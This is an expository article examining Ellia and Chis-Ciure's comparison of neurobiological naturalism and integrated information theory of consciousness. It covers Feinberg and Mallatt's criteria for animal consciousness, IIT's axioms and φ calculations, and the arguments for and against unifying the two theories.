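# Ellia and Chis-Ciure's comparison of neurobiological naturalism and integrated information theory

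## What the paper compares and why

Consciousness researchers ask how physical systems such as brains come to have experiences, and which systems have them. They have many competing theories but haven't agreed on one. In *Consciousness and Complexity*, Ellia and Chis-Ciure (2022) compare two of these theories and ask whether a single model could bring them together. In neurobiological naturalism (NN), the psychiatrist Todd Feinberg and the evolutionary neuroscientist Jon Mallatt hold that consciousness emerges only in living animals with complex brains. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed integrated information theory (IIT), according to which an experience is identical with a certain kind of physical cause-and-effect structure, whatever material that structure occurs in.

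In their *Consciousness and Cognition* paper, Ellia and Chis-Ciure conclude that nobody can unify the two theories at present because their underlying assumptions differ too much, though later work could bring them closer. The theories disagree most concretely about conscious machines, which IIT allows and NN all but rules out.

### The authors

Both authors came to the comparison from the IIT side. Each listed an affiliation with the psychiatry department of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where Tononi works, and Chis-Ciure also listed the philosophy faculty of the University of Bucharest. In a doctoral thesis that Tononi co-supervised, *Integrated Information Theory* (2021), Ellia set out to show that IIT can offer an empirically testable solution to the mind-body problem. Chis-Ciure was a Fulbright PhD student in Tononi's laboratory and later joined the neuroscientist Anil Seth's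 laboratory at the University of Sussex, according to the Wolfram Institute's *Robert Chis-Ciure* page. In *Facing up to the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Chis-Ciure and Ellia (2021) had argued that IIT can withstand the best-known philosophical challenge to any science of experience.

Ellia and Chis-Ciure favour IIT, although they set out to describe each theory neutrally. Their account can be checked against Mallatt's own comparison, *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (2021), which he wrote at their initiative and which favours NN's way of building a theory. Mallatt reports what Ellia told him about IIT, and Ellia and Chis-Ciure report what Mallatt told them about machines. These exchanges make it less likely that either side has misdescribed the other.

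### Searle's theory and Feinberg and Mallatt's

Ellia and Chis-Ciure compare IIT with Feinberg and Mallatt's neurobiological naturalism (NN), which is easy to confuse with "biological naturalism", the theory of the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). The preprint's bibliography lists two works by Searle, from 1992 and 2007, but the text does not analyse his views, and its conclusions about NN do not automatically apply to his theory.

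Searle writes in *The Problem of Consciousness* that lower-level processes in the brain cause conscious states, and that these states are themselves higher-level features of the brain. He compares them to solidity. The behaviour of an ice cube's molecules explains why the cube is solid, though no single molecule is solid. On this view, thirst is related to neurons roughly as solidity is to molecules. The analogy is imperfect, as Searle knew, because a thirst exists only as somebody's thirst, while anyone can inspect an ice cube.

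Searle allowed that things other than brains might be conscious, but he denied that running the right program would be enough. He pointed out that people have built artificial hearts and might one day build a conscious machine, though nobody can say how until somebody knows how the brain produces consciousness. Some recent authors add to the confusion by using "biological naturalism" for the stronger claim that consciousness requires life.

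Feinberg was already using the name "neurobiological naturalism" (NN) in *Neuroontology, neurobiological naturalism, and consciousness* (2012), before his joint papers with Mallatt. Mallatt credits Searle's theory as the inspiration for NN, and takes from it a research plan and the principle that mental events have exclusively physical causes. Under the plan, investigators first look for neural correlates of consciousness, the features of a brain that reliably accompany experience. They then test whether a correlate is a cause by checking whether producing it makes an unconscious subject conscious and shutting it down makes a conscious subject unconscious. Finally, they develop a general theory of why those causes have that effect, a step that Searle thought was still a long way off. Mallatt needs this plan to answer critics who complain that a list of correlates never identifies causes.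 He replies that finding correlates is only the first step.

Feinberg and Mallatt add a good deal to Searle's account, chiefly an evolutionary history and a survey of which animals have the relevant kind of brain. According to Feinberg's *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025), Searle accepted that objective descriptions of the brain and first-person experience cannot replace each other, and saw no threat to science in this, but never explained how the divide arises. Feinberg tries to explain it, and now calls his version of the theory neurobiological emergentism.

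### The concepts in dispute

Ellia and Chis-Ciure treat "phenomenal consciousness", "primary consciousness" and "sensory consciousness" as synonyms, and say that nothing substantial in their argument depends on the choice. All three terms mean having any experience at all. If a hooked fish feels pain, it is phenomenally conscious, even if it never reflects on the pain or on itself.

The hard problem, as the philosopher David Chalmers named it, is why physical processes should come with experience. Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, approach it through an example from the philosopher Joseph Levine. Suppose researchers discover that pain goes with the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. They may then understand how injury triggers pain and how pain makes an animal pull away. Levine argued that they would still not understand why the firing feels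 like pain, since nothing about it seems to fit that feeling better than some other. He called this the explanatory gap.

Not everyone accepts that the hard problem of consciousness is as hard as its name suggests. Chalmers's version relies on philosophical zombies, imaginary beings identical to humans except that they have no experiences. Mallatt objects that this premise unfairly rules out any scientific answer, and he leaves it to those who invoke zombies to show that such beings could exist. IIT's supporters start from experience and work towards the physical world, so they never have to explain how experience arises from matter.

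A substrate is a physical system that is a candidate for having experience. In IIT, it is a set of connected units in some state, such as a group of neurons with some firing and others silent. The circuits of a computer chip could also be a candidate.

A feature is emergent when a whole system has it but the system's parts do not. A living cell, for example, is made of molecules that are not alive. Feinberg and Mallatt defend weak emergence, the view that the parts and their interactions are enough to explain the new feature. Defenders of strong emergence hold that no known property of neurons could ever explain experience. Feinberg and Mallatt think a conscious brain differs from a simpler one in degree, but so greatly that the difference looks like one in kind.

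Multiple realizability is the possibility that the same kind of experience occurs in physically different systems. Feinberg and Mallatt argue that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as the octopus evolved consciousness independently, from a common ancestor that had no brain. If they are right, differently built brains can produce consciousness, much as roadworks, bad weather or too many cars can each cause a traffic jam.

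Computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, is easily confused with multiple realizability but is a stronger thesis. If it is true, a computer that performed the same computations as a brain during a toothache would also have a toothache, whatever its hardware. IIT's proponents accept multiple realizability but reject computational functionalism. They allow many kinds of substrate, but hold that two systems with identical inputs and outputs may differ completely in what they experience. NN is incompatible with computational functionalism for a different reason, since it includes life and a nervous system among the requirements for consciousness.

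### Why anyone expected common ground

Proponents of NN suggested that the two theories were related. In their 2016 book *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness*, Feinberg and Mallatt described Tononi's view that a system is more conscious the more integrated information it has, meaning information that the whole specifies beyond what its parts do. They agreed with the emphasis that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch place on organised interactions and feedback between centres in the brain. In an article from the same year, they listed information integration among the ideas that NN shares with other theories. Mallatt later argued that a brain that is complex in NN's sense would score high on IIT's measure because it has many interacting parts arranged in levels, with signals running in both directions. He concludes that the two theories define complexity in essentially the same way.

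This agreement is more limited than it sounds, because in the book Feinberg and Mallatt endorse the importance of feedback, a much weaker claim than that consciousness is integrated information. Mallatt himself remarks that many other theories also emphasise feedback, so the similarity gives no special reason to pair NN with IIT. Ellia and Chis-Ciure took the similarity as a reason to look for deeper differences.

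Their other motive was a proposal by the philosopher Wanja Wiese. Wiese (2020), in *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, argued that the field should look for what its existing theories share. All of them probably contain some false assumptions, he reasoned, and the assumptions they have in common are more likely to be true than those of yet another new theory. He called the result a minimal unifying model and set three conditions for it:

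1. It specifies only necessary properties of consciousness, and does not claim that they are sufficient.
2. It describes those properties in general terms that later work can make more specific. Wiese compares the way "coloured" can narrow to "blue", and "blue" to "azure".
3. It integrates existing theories by bringing out assumptions that they share.

Wiese's own candidate was information generation, the ability to store information in compressed form and later expand it into a detailed representation that suits the present purpose. Other researchers had suggested that this ability might be sufficient for consciousness, but Wiese thought that claim was too strong. A variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it, generates information in this sense but cannot act, and he suggested that this alone may be reason to doubt that it has experiences.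 He argued that information generation is more plausible as a necessary condition, because many existing theories already imply it.

Wiese considered the objection that unification is premature. Physicists try to unify quantum mechanics and general relativity because both are well established and cover different parts of nature, whereas theories of consciousness are rivals and any of them may be false. He replied that a theory of consciousness must both define the experience to be explained and explain it. A minimal unifying model mainly helps with the definition, which researchers might agree on before they settle on an explanation.

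Rorot (2021) took up the idea in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, applying the same three conditions to theories that treat the brain as making probabilistic predictions, and proposed precision and complexity as the shared elements. But *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, a 2025 article, reports that critics have objected to information as the unifying feature. It also remains unclear whether theorists will give up their own conceptions of consciousness for a common one.

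### Five questions

Ellia and Chis-Ciure take over Wiese's distinction between defining experience and explaining it. They call the way a theory defines the experience it sets out to explain its framework assumption, and they look for framework assumptions that NN and IIT share. To find them, they put five questions to each theory:

1. What is the nature of consciousness?
2. In what way does consciousness exist?
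3. How is an experience related to its substrate?
4. How does the theory tell conscious systems from nonconscious ones?
5. How does it explain the character of a system's consciousness?

The first three questions belong to ontology, the study of what exists, and the other two to epistemology, the study of knowledge. For a honeybee on a yellow flower, the ontological questions are what sort of thing the bee's experience is, whether it is a basic part of the world or a product of something else, and how it relates to the bee's brain. The epistemological questions are how a researcher could establish that the bee has any experience, and what accounts for the particular way yellow looks to it.

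Ellia and Chis-Ciure give two reasons for comparing the theories' philosophical assumptions and leaving the technical details aside. One is that the details have little in common. Both neurobiological naturalism (NN) and integrated information theory (IIT) give an important role to a brain whose specialised parts work as a whole. NN treats this as an anatomical trait made possible by long chains of interacting neurons, while IIT treats it as a mathematical property of a network, assessed by partitioning the network and checking what the whole does beyond its parts. Mallatt had a similar difficulty with evidence, because IIT's predictions focus on the human cerebral cortex and NN's on animals that have no cortex. Chis-Ciure has since worked on empirical comparison too, publishing with Melloni and Northoff (2024) an index for systematically comparing theories of consciousness by their measures.

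Ellia and Chis-Ciure's other reason is that unifying theories depends more on agreement about what needs explaining than on matching technical parts. If two theories take incompatible positions on what consciousness is, a shared interest in feedback will not unify them. A theory's ontology also limits what kind of explanation it can offer. A theorist who holds that consciousness is fundamental cannot reduce it to something else, and one who holds that it has no effects cannot also say that it controls brain activity.

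This second reason is more open to dispute. Wiese asked for a necessary property that existing theories imply, and his own example, information generation, is an ability that a system has or lacks. Two theorists could agree that consciousness requires such an ability but disagree about whether consciousness is fundamental. NN and IIT are likely to differ widely on the ultimate nature of experience, and Ellia and Chis-Ciure acknowledge that they concentrate on the extremes of a continuous range of positions.

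## How each theory decides what is conscious

In neurobiological naturalism (NN), Feinberg and Mallatt pick outward signs of experience, find the animals that show them, and list what those animals' brains share. In integrated information theory, Tononi and his colleagues begin with their own experience and work out what a physical system would need in order to have experiences. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same system is conscious, and for many systems only NN currently leads to any conclusion.

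### NN's two assumptions

A crab can't report what it feels, so anyone who wants to know whether crabs are conscious has to rely on indirect evidence. Feinberg and Mallatt (2019), in *Subjectivity “Demystified”*, make two assumptions about what counts:

- An animal experiences mental images if its brain organises input from several senses into detailed maps of its surroundings and body. In such a map, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places, such as adjacent patches of the visual field.
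- An animal has good and bad feelings if it can learn complex new behaviour from rewards and punishments.

Mallatt defends the assumption about maps by arguing that detailed maps take energy to build, so an animal that has them presumably uses them as reference images for moving about. He thinks learning from reward is double evidence of feeling, because the reward first attracted the animal and the animal later recalled it. Neither argument is conclusive, since a map could guide an animal's movements, and a reward could change its habits, without the animal experiencing anything.

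Mallatt accepts that the assumptions are tentative and now calls them premises that evidence could overturn. Researchers could study how interfering with mapped sensory pathways affects conscious images, and whether complex learning in humans always comes with consciousness. The most direct tests need subjects who can say what they experienced, so applying the results to a crab would still require extrapolating.

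Mallatt prefers to judge complex learning by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's standard of unlimited associative learning. Simple conditioning doesn't count. An animal meets the standard if it can learn about new combinations of stimuli, build on what it has already learned to learn more, connect a cue with a delayed outcome, and come to like what it used to avoid.

Feinberg and Mallatt found that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods satisfied both assumptions. Arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs, are the most controversial. The evidence for bees is that they can learn a complicated visual pattern that marks food, and that they are more likely to approach an ambiguous cue after an unexpected taste of a reward. Researchers use a similar test for positive emotion in other animals. Jumping spiders can follow a route to prey that they saw only briefly from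 a distance, which suggests that they keep a mental image of the route.

The case that all other arthropods are conscious is weaker. Feinberg and Mallatt argue that every arthropod brain follows the same plan, including fossil brains about 520 million years old, but a shared plan doesn't show that a mite can learn what a bee can.

Feinberg and Mallatt picked out three groups of animals, then compiled their list of special neurobiological features by looking for further traits that the groups share and simpler animals lack. Ellia and Chis-Ciure remark that the list seemed stipulated in earlier work, until later papers set out the assumptions behind it. The list's validity depends on those assumptions. If sensory maps and complex learning can occur without experience, some of the animals the list describes may not be conscious.

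### Three levels of requirements

Ellia and Chis-Ciure sort NN's requirements into three levels. A system needs all of them to be conscious.

The lowest level is life, the only level a bacterium reaches. A living thing has a boundary between itself and its environment, consists of one or more cells, and acts in ways that help it survive. Feinberg and Mallatt think the boundary matters because a subject needs a body of its own to have a point of view.

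Organisms at the next level have multicellular bodies, neurons, reflexes and a simple core brain, which keeps the body's internal conditions stable and controls arousal. Feinberg and Mallatt place most worms and slugs here because these animals seem to rely on reflexes and basic movement routines.

The special neurobiological features make up the highest level:

- a large number of neurons, of many types
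- elaborate sense organs, such as eyes that form images
- pathways with several stages of processing, and signals that run both up and down them
- sensory maps, and neurons that mark stimuli as good or bad
- connections to the brain regions that prepare movement
- selective attention and more extensive memory

The stages of these pathways can lie far apart in the brain, unlike the tissues of a kidney, which sit inside the organ they make up. Long connections let the stages work together, so an animal can combine what it sees, hears and touches. In Feinberg and Mallatt's view, a single neuron is alive but not conscious, because consciousness appears only once many stages interact.

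They put the minimum number of neurons at roughly 100,000, but print the figure with a question mark. This number can't be a strict cut-off if all arthropods are conscious, because the smallest parasitic wasps have fewer than 10,000 neurons in their brains.

Mallatt predicts that the special features will rise and fall together. He suggests checking this in animals near the border of consciousness, such as certain land snails and the alciopids, a family of marine worms with well-developed eyes. An animal with a large brain but very little memory would count against NN. This tests whether the features occur together, but a positive result would leave open whether animals that have them feel anything.

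Feinberg and Mallatt date the first conscious animals to about 560 to 520 million years ago, around the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups first appear in the fossil record. They think the first predators drove the evolution of consciousness, because animals that hunted or had to escape hunters benefited from sharp vision and other senses that work at a distance, and from strong motives to attack or flee. The date depends on uncertain assumptions about which physical features indicate consciousness, since fossils can preserve eyes and the outlines of a brain but not experiences.

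### Four gaps that NN closes and two that remain

Feinberg and Mallatt divide the mystery of consciousness into four explanatory gaps:

- **Referral:** people feel a pain in the foot, although the relevant neural activity is in the brain.
- **Mental unity:** a brain has a vast number of separate neurons, but a person sees one scene.
- **Mental causation:** a feeling such as thirst seems able to move a physical body.
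- **Qualia:** experiences have particular felt qualities, such as the redness of red.

Feinberg and Mallatt believe that biologists can close all four gaps by explaining how the special features work and how they evolved. Their explanation of qualia is an example. Light, pressure and airborne chemicals are physically different, and the nervous system handles them through different pathways. If they all felt alike, an animal would lose the information that makes each sense useful. Feinberg and Mallatt conclude that the quality of an experience lies in the neural state itself and isn't added to it.

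This explains well why red feels different from pain, but less well why red feels the way it does, which was Levine's original complaint. Two sensations could swap their qualities and still be just as easy to tell apart.

Feinberg and Mallatt also accept two divides that no explanation will remove, which they call irreducibilities. The *auto-irreducibility* is that a subject's experience never reveals the neurons that produce it. Somebody looking at a lemon sees yellow but isn't aware of the cells involved. The *allo-irreducibility* is that an outside observer can't have the subject's experience, however good the recordings of the subject's brain. Mallatt's explanation for both is physical. No nerve connections give a subject access to the workings of their own neurons, and none run from one person's brain to another's.

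In neurobiological naturalism, life and the special features separate conscious systems from the rest. The two divides don't help anyone detect consciousness. A liver, for example, also has no access to the workings of its own cells, but nobody concludes from this that it has a private point of view.

### IIT's axioms and postulates

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) present the current version of IIT in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from the claim that experience exists, which they consider impossible to doubt because doubting is itself an experience. They then identify IIT's axioms, five properties that, in their view, every conceivable experience must have.

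Each axiom of integrated information theory (IIT) states a property of experience, and a matching postulate turns that property into a requirement on a physical substrate. The translation relies on IIT's criterion for physical existence, which is cause-effect power. The table uses Albantakis and colleagues' example of waking up and seeing one's bedroom.

| Property | Axiom: what is true of the experience | Postulate: what the substrate needs |
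|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the person who has it. | It has causes and effects within itself. |
| Information | It is this particular experience. | Its present state picks out one particular cause and one particular effect. |
| Integration | It is a single whole. The left side of the room is not a separate experience from the right. | It picks them out as a whole, so that dividing it would make a difference. |
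| Exclusion | It has definite borders. It includes the wall ahead but not the wall behind. | It consists of one definite set of units. |
| Composition | It has a structure: a body on a bed, a bed in a room. | Its subsets have causes and effects of their own, which overlap. |

Albantakis and colleagues claim certainty for the axioms but not for the postulates, which they call an inference to a good explanation. A critic could therefore agree that every experience is unified and still doubt that its unity requires this kind of causal unity in the brain.

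Mallatt finds the axioms convincing as a description of human experience, but asks how anyone can know that the list is complete. Albantakis and colleagues answer that the other candidates fail their test, because they think we can conceive of an experience without space, the passage of time, a sense of self or any mood. Excluding mood sharply distinguishes IIT from NN, which takes evidence of good and bad feelings as one of its two starting points.

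According to IIT's supporters, the postulates are necessary and also sufficient, and they mention neither life nor neurons.

### What IIT identifies with experience

Supporters of IIT identify an experience with the cause-effect structure that certain neurons specify, which depends on what the neurons could do as well as on what they are doing. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, illustrate this with a dark sky. Many neurons in a person's visual areas may be silent, but they could still respond and affect one another, so they contribute to the experience of a wide, dark expanse. If something disabled those neurons, that part of the experience would disappear, even though they would be just as silent as before.

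The shape of the cause-effect structure is supposed to explain what the experience is like. The structure consists of *distinctions* and *relations*. A distinction is a cause and an effect that some subset of units specifies and that can't be broken down into independent parts. Relations are the overlaps between distinctions. Haun and Tononi tried to explain the experience of space in these terms. They observed that any spot in the visual field overlaps other spots, merges with them into larger spots and contains smaller ones, and looked for a physical system with a matching structure.

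Haun and Tononi's main model, the "eight-node grid" that Ellia and Chis-Ciure mention, was a simulated row of eight units. Each unit could be on or off and was linked to itself and its immediate neighbours. The researchers checked the 255 possible subsets of units while all eight were off, and found 133 distinctions, 7,976 relations between pairs of distinctions and more than 870,000 among groups of three. Most of the distinctions overlapped, merged and contained one another as spots do. When the researchers scrambled the links, the network had more distinctions, 153, but none had this full spatial arrangement.

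The comparison shows that how units are connected can matter more than how many distinctions they produce. It is weaker evidence that the structure *is* an experience, because the proposed match is between a mathematical structure and a fairly coarse description of what seeing is like. Haun and Tononi chose space because introspection reveals more of its structure than that of colour or pain, but they concede that introspection can't reveal individual distinctions.

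### φs and Φ

Ellia and Chis-Ciure base their account on the previous version of integrated information theory (IIT), from Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi's *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). In that version, a single quantity, ΦMax, both identified the conscious system and measured how much consciousness it had. IIT 4.0 uses a separate quantity for each task.

Integrated information theory uses system integrated information, φs, to determine which units belong together. Researchers calculate how much a set of units loses when divided at its weakest point, then compare the result with that of every overlapping set. The set with the highest value is a complex. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, in which one pair has a φs of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and one member of the pair has 0.04 alone. The pair is the complex, and the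 third unit is outside it even though it interacts with the pair.

Φ then measures the amount of consciousness. It is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations in the complex's cause-effect structure. In the three-unit example, researchers would calculate Φ for the pair, not the trio.

IIT's definitions are still changing. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) adds a term to φs for the range of states that a system makes available to itself, so numerical results from IIT 4.0 may not be final.

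### A two-unit example

A simplified example shows what it means to divide a system at its weakest point. Suppose two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and at every step each copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, at the next step A will be off and B on, with probability 1.

Now replace the signal from A to B with a coin toss. A still copies B and turns off as before, but B turns on only half the time. The probability of the correct next state has fallen from 1 to 1/2. Measured in bits, the loss is

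log₂(1 ÷ ½) = log₂ 2 = 1.

Cutting the link from B to A has the same effect. The pair loses one bit under even the least harmful one-way cut, so A and B form an integrated whole.

Suppose instead that B copies A, while A ignores B and keeps its own state. B has no effect on A, so a cut in that direction changes nothing. The probability of the correct next state stays at 1, and the loss is log₂ 1 = 0. IIT measures a system's integration at its weakest point, so the pair's integration is zero, however strongly A controls B. IIT's supporters reason that a unit that can't affect the rest of a system isn't part of it. A could still count as a minimal system by itself, since its state affects its own next state.

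This calculation covers only part of the IIT 4.0 procedure for φs, and calculating Φ would take more steps. The full procedure for φs also includes causes and adjusts for the number of links that each cut breaks. For the units that copy each other, one-way and two-way cuts then tie, and the rule for ties selects the larger loss, so φs is 2. In the other case, φs is still zero, because it is always zero unless signals can travel from every unit to every other.

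### A roundworm, an insect and a grid

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a nervous system of about 300 neurons and no image-forming eyes. It lacks the special features, and Feinberg and Mallatt class such worms as nonconscious.

IIT has no comparable verdict on the worm. The worm's neurons form loops, so its nervous system doesn't automatically fail IIT's test as the one-way pair does, and it probably contains at least one small complex. Researchers would have to calculate whether that complex includes most of the nervous system or only a few cells. Mallatt has urged IIT's proponents to study this worm, because their work jumps from tiny networks to the human cortex. A complete analysis would be enormous. Even if each neuron had only two states, the whole system would have about 10⁹¹ states, and researchers would need to know where each one leads.

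Under NN, insects are conscious, with better behavioural support for a bee than for a mite. Oizumi and colleagues list fruit flies, newborn babies and bats as cases that need a theory because we can't settle them by asking the subject, but they don't say whether the fly is conscious. Ellia and Chis-Ciure confirm that, under IIT, whether a particular physical system is conscious remains open until somebody has worked out its cause-effect structure.

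The eight-node grid fails NN's test at the lowest level because it isn't alive. Ellia and Chis-Ciure write that, under IIT, even such a grid can in principle have an experience, and they cite Haun and Tononi. But Haun and Tononi were interested in the quality of experience, not its quantity, so they left out the calculation of Φ. They describe what a grid's experience would be like if it had one, without computing whether the eight units form a complex.

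Researchers have come closer to calculating whether a similar network is conscious under IIT. *Of maps and grids* (Grasso, Haun and Tononi, 2021) compared two simulated systems that turned an eye towards a bright dot. Each had a middle layer of seven units, each responding to its own part of the visual field. Neighbouring units were linked in the "grid" but not in the "map". The systems performed almost equally well, but the grid met IIT's requirements for a single entity, while the map counted as seven separate ones.

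NN would count neither network as conscious. In an animal, however, Feinberg and Mallatt treat sensory maps as a sign of experience, whereas Grasso and colleagues deny that a map without sideways links could support any experience of space. Grasso's group suggests that this is why people are unaware of activity in the pretectal nuclei, brain regions that help to control eye reflexes and contain maps with few such links. NN's supporters could reach the same conclusion about these nuclei, because their list also requires extensive two-way signalling between the stages of a sensory pathway.

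## Why the authors say the theories cannot be unified

Supporters of neurobiological naturalism (NN) and integrated information theory (IIT) could agree that people are unaware of activity in the pretectal nuclei and still disagree about what awareness is. Ellia and Chis-Ciure think the disagreement about what awareness is prevents unification. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. A single model can unify two theories of consciousness, even in Wiese's minimal sense, only if the theories share enough assumptions about the experience they set out to explain.
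2. NN and IIT do not share enough of these assumptions.
3. Therefore, nobody can unify NN and IIT at present.

Ellia and Chis-Ciure support the claim that the theories differ with a detailed comparison. They say much less to defend the claim that unification requires shared assumptions of this sort, although their conclusion depends equally on both claims.

### Five similarities and four contrasts

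Ellia and Chis-Ciure grant five similarities, which they list in a footnote:

- Both theories appeal to known physical processes and to nothing occult.
- Both emphasise organised feedback.
- Both start from explicit assumptions: IIT's axioms, and NN's assumptions about sensory maps and learning.
- Both distinguish having an experience from describing it.
- Both imply that consciousness is multiply realizable.

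Some of these similarities are shallow. Feinberg and Mallatt take the physical world for granted and ask how experience arose in it. Tononi regards the physical world as a very good conjecture that people make from within their own consciousness, and in IIT "physical" simply means having cause-effect power. IIT's supporters also consider its axioms certain, while Mallatt expects that evidence could overturn his starting assumptions. The agreement about describing experience goes deeper. Both theories hold that even a complete description of someone's toothache would not reproduce the pain, and that no outside observer could experience that toothache.

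Against these similarities, Ellia and Chis-Ciure set four contrasts:

| Question | NN | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| How does consciousness exist? | It emerges when a system meets all three levels of requirements. | It is fundamental. |
| What can have it? | Only a neurobiological system. | Anything with the right causal structure. |
| What explains its presence and character? | Biological principles and features, with their evolutionary and philosophical context. | Causal structure, in mathematical terms. |
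| Where does the theory start? | From observations of the physical world. | From the properties of experience. |

"Fundamental" here means that consciousness can't be reduced to anything else. IIT still identifies an experience with a cause-effect structure, but this differs from the older identity theory of the philosopher U. T. Place, who identified experiences with brain processes. According to Tononi, the neurons exist *as* that structure and don't produce it as something separate.

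The difference affects whether it makes sense to ask when consciousness first appeared in the history of life. Feinberg and Mallatt answer that it appeared around the Cambrian explosion. On Mallatt's reading, IIT allows no such threshold, because there has been some consciousness ever since the first elementary particles interacted.

The main obstacle to unification, if there is one, is the theories' disagreement about how consciousness exists and what can have it. Their differences in explanation and starting point are less of an obstacle, because people can reach the same conclusion by different routes.

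### Could feedback unify the theories?

A minimal model could propose that a system is conscious only if signals inside it can travel in loops. IIT's supporters would have to accept this, because system integrated information is zero unless signals can get from every unit to every other. Feinberg and Mallatt would accept it too, since their special features include two-way signalling between the stages of a sensory pathway. Neither side would have to change its view on whether consciousness is fundamental.

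The proposal also seems to meet Wiese's conditions. It states a necessary property without calling it sufficient, and it makes explicit an assumption that both theories share. Supporters of NN can specify it further in terms of connections between neurons, and supporters of IIT can do so in terms of cause-effect power.

Integration is a less promising candidate for unifying the theories, because it is an anatomical trait in neurobiological naturalism and a mathematical property in integrated information theory. A definition general enough to cover both would probably require little more than that the parts affect one another, which amounts to feedback.

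Ellia and Chis-Ciure don't discuss a model like this, but their text suggests how they would answer. They hold that unification depends on shared assumptions about what is to be explained, whereas feedback is part of the explanation. Two eighteenth-century chemists could have agreed that nothing burns without air, but this wouldn't have unified their theories of burning if one thought burning releases a substance and the other thought it takes one up.

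This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with Ellia and Chis-Ciure's statement elsewhere that the two theories have "the same explanandum" (thing to be explained). They presumably mean that both theories are about raw experience but characterise it differently. If so, they still need to show that a minimal model has to decide between these characterisations, because the chemists had a true and useful necessary condition for burning before anyone knew which of them was right.

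A better objection is that the feedback model isn't informative enough. It would fit many other theories just as well, and supporters of NN and IIT would learn nothing from it that they don't already believe. But this objection only concerns the model's usefulness, whereas Ellia and Chis-Ciure conclude that even minimal unification is out of reach. Their argument is convincing against a merger of the two theories, but less convincing against a modest statement of what the theories have in common.

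Ellia and Chis-Ciure would have welcomed unifying the theories. IIT has the mathematics that NN lacks, and NN has a detailed account of how consciousness evolved, which they admit IIT mostly does not address. In some related work, simulated creatures develop more internal connections when they evolve in more complex environments. Ellia and Chis-Ciure also do not rule out that later developments will bring the theories closer together.

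One such development may already exist. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, describe a distinction between strong and weak IIT. Strong IIT identifies every experience with the quantities in the theory. Weak IIT uses similar quantities only as correlates to help explain consciousness in particular experiments. Supporters of weak IIT needn't say that consciousness is fundamental, so they could work with Feinberg and Mallatt, who are also looking for correlates. Tononi's supporters might reply that weak IIT leaves out the theory's main claim. That seems right, so the obstacle to unification is this claim and not everything that IIT's supporters have developed.

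Emotion may also connect the two theories. Mallatt complains that IIT research has neglected good and bad feelings, which are central to NN. He reports Ellia's reply that a cause-effect structure could in principle include positive and negative values.

### Mallatt's comparison of methods

Mallatt's own comparison is less about what consciousness is than about how researchers should build a theory of it. He calls IIT deductive because its supporters go from general axioms to postulates and then to predictions, and NN inductive because he and Feinberg generalised from observations of particular animals.

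Mallatt objects that evidence comes into IIT too late. If one step in a long chain of reasoning is wrong, everything after it may be wrong too, and careful mathematics won't reveal the mistake. His example is the Banach–Tarski theorem, which proves that one can cut a solid ball into pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each as large as the original. The proof is valid, but nobody can do this with a real ball. He proposes a rule called Empirical Evaluation Delay, which favors, other things being equal, the theory whose builders tested each important step along the way.

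Mallatt considers the reply that deductive theories are respectable in science and that IIT's supporters do test their predictions. He answers that these tests support the theory only broadly and don't check its individual steps. He also suspects that people who have worked on an elaborate theory for decades will be reluctant to abandon it if an early step turns out to be wrong.

The criticism of IIT is fair, but NN has a similar delay in testing. Feinberg and Mallatt gathered evidence early about which animals have sensory maps and complex learning, but it couldn't show whether these features indicate experience. Mallatt acknowledges that the later steps of NN still need testing.

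Mallatt's claim that both theories define complexity in essentially the same way is harder to accept. Even if brains that are complex in NN's sense also score high on IIT's measure, this shows only that the two kinds of complexity are correlated in brains, as height and weight are in children.

They can also come apart. According to Barrett and colleagues, a flat grid of inactive logic gates, each linked to its neighbours, has a Φ that grows without limit as the grid gets bigger. The grid has no hierarchy of the kind that NN requires. (Barrett and colleagues don't think this refutes IIT, because the grid's experience would be an empty, unchanging space, however high its Φ.)

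Ellia and Chis-Ciure note that NN lacks strict mathematical definitions of complexity and emergence, and suggest developing them in future research. Without these definitions, nobody can establish that the two theories mean the same thing by "complexity".

### Can anyone calculate Φ?

IIT gives a precise rule for detecting consciousness, which is to find a maximum of integrated information. But Barrett and colleagues argue that the formulas don't specify a definite answer for real physical systems, including brains. They see this as a more basic problem than the size of the calculation, which the roundworm example illustrated, because a faster computer wouldn't solve it.

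To apply the formulas, a researcher has to choose how to divide the system into units, how long a time step to use, and which states to distinguish. Barrett and colleagues call each choice a graining. For each graining, the researcher needs the probability of every next state given the present state alone, but many grainings don't provide this.

Suppose a neuron can't fire for two milliseconds after it last fired, and a researcher records only whether it is firing in each millisecond. A neuron that is silent now can't fire in the next millisecond if it fired one millisecond ago, but it might if it has been silent for a while. The present state, "silent", therefore doesn't determine the probability that the neuron will fire next.

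The researcher could avoid this problem by also recording the time since the neuron last fired. But IIT requires comparing all possible grainings, so the ones that cause the problem remain in the calculation. One proposed solution is to treat every possible past as equally likely, but the results don't always converge as the researcher includes longer pasts.

Voltages are another problem because IIT's calculations begin by treating all states as equally likely, which is impossible for a quantity that varies continuously without fixed limits.

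Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, and they don't know whether anyone can repair the formulas. The published calculations concern small imaginary networks, whose units have a few definite states and no memory. Barrett and colleagues still credit IIT's supporters with linking grid-like networks to the experience of space and chain-like networks to the feeling of time passing, because neither result requires a value for Φ.

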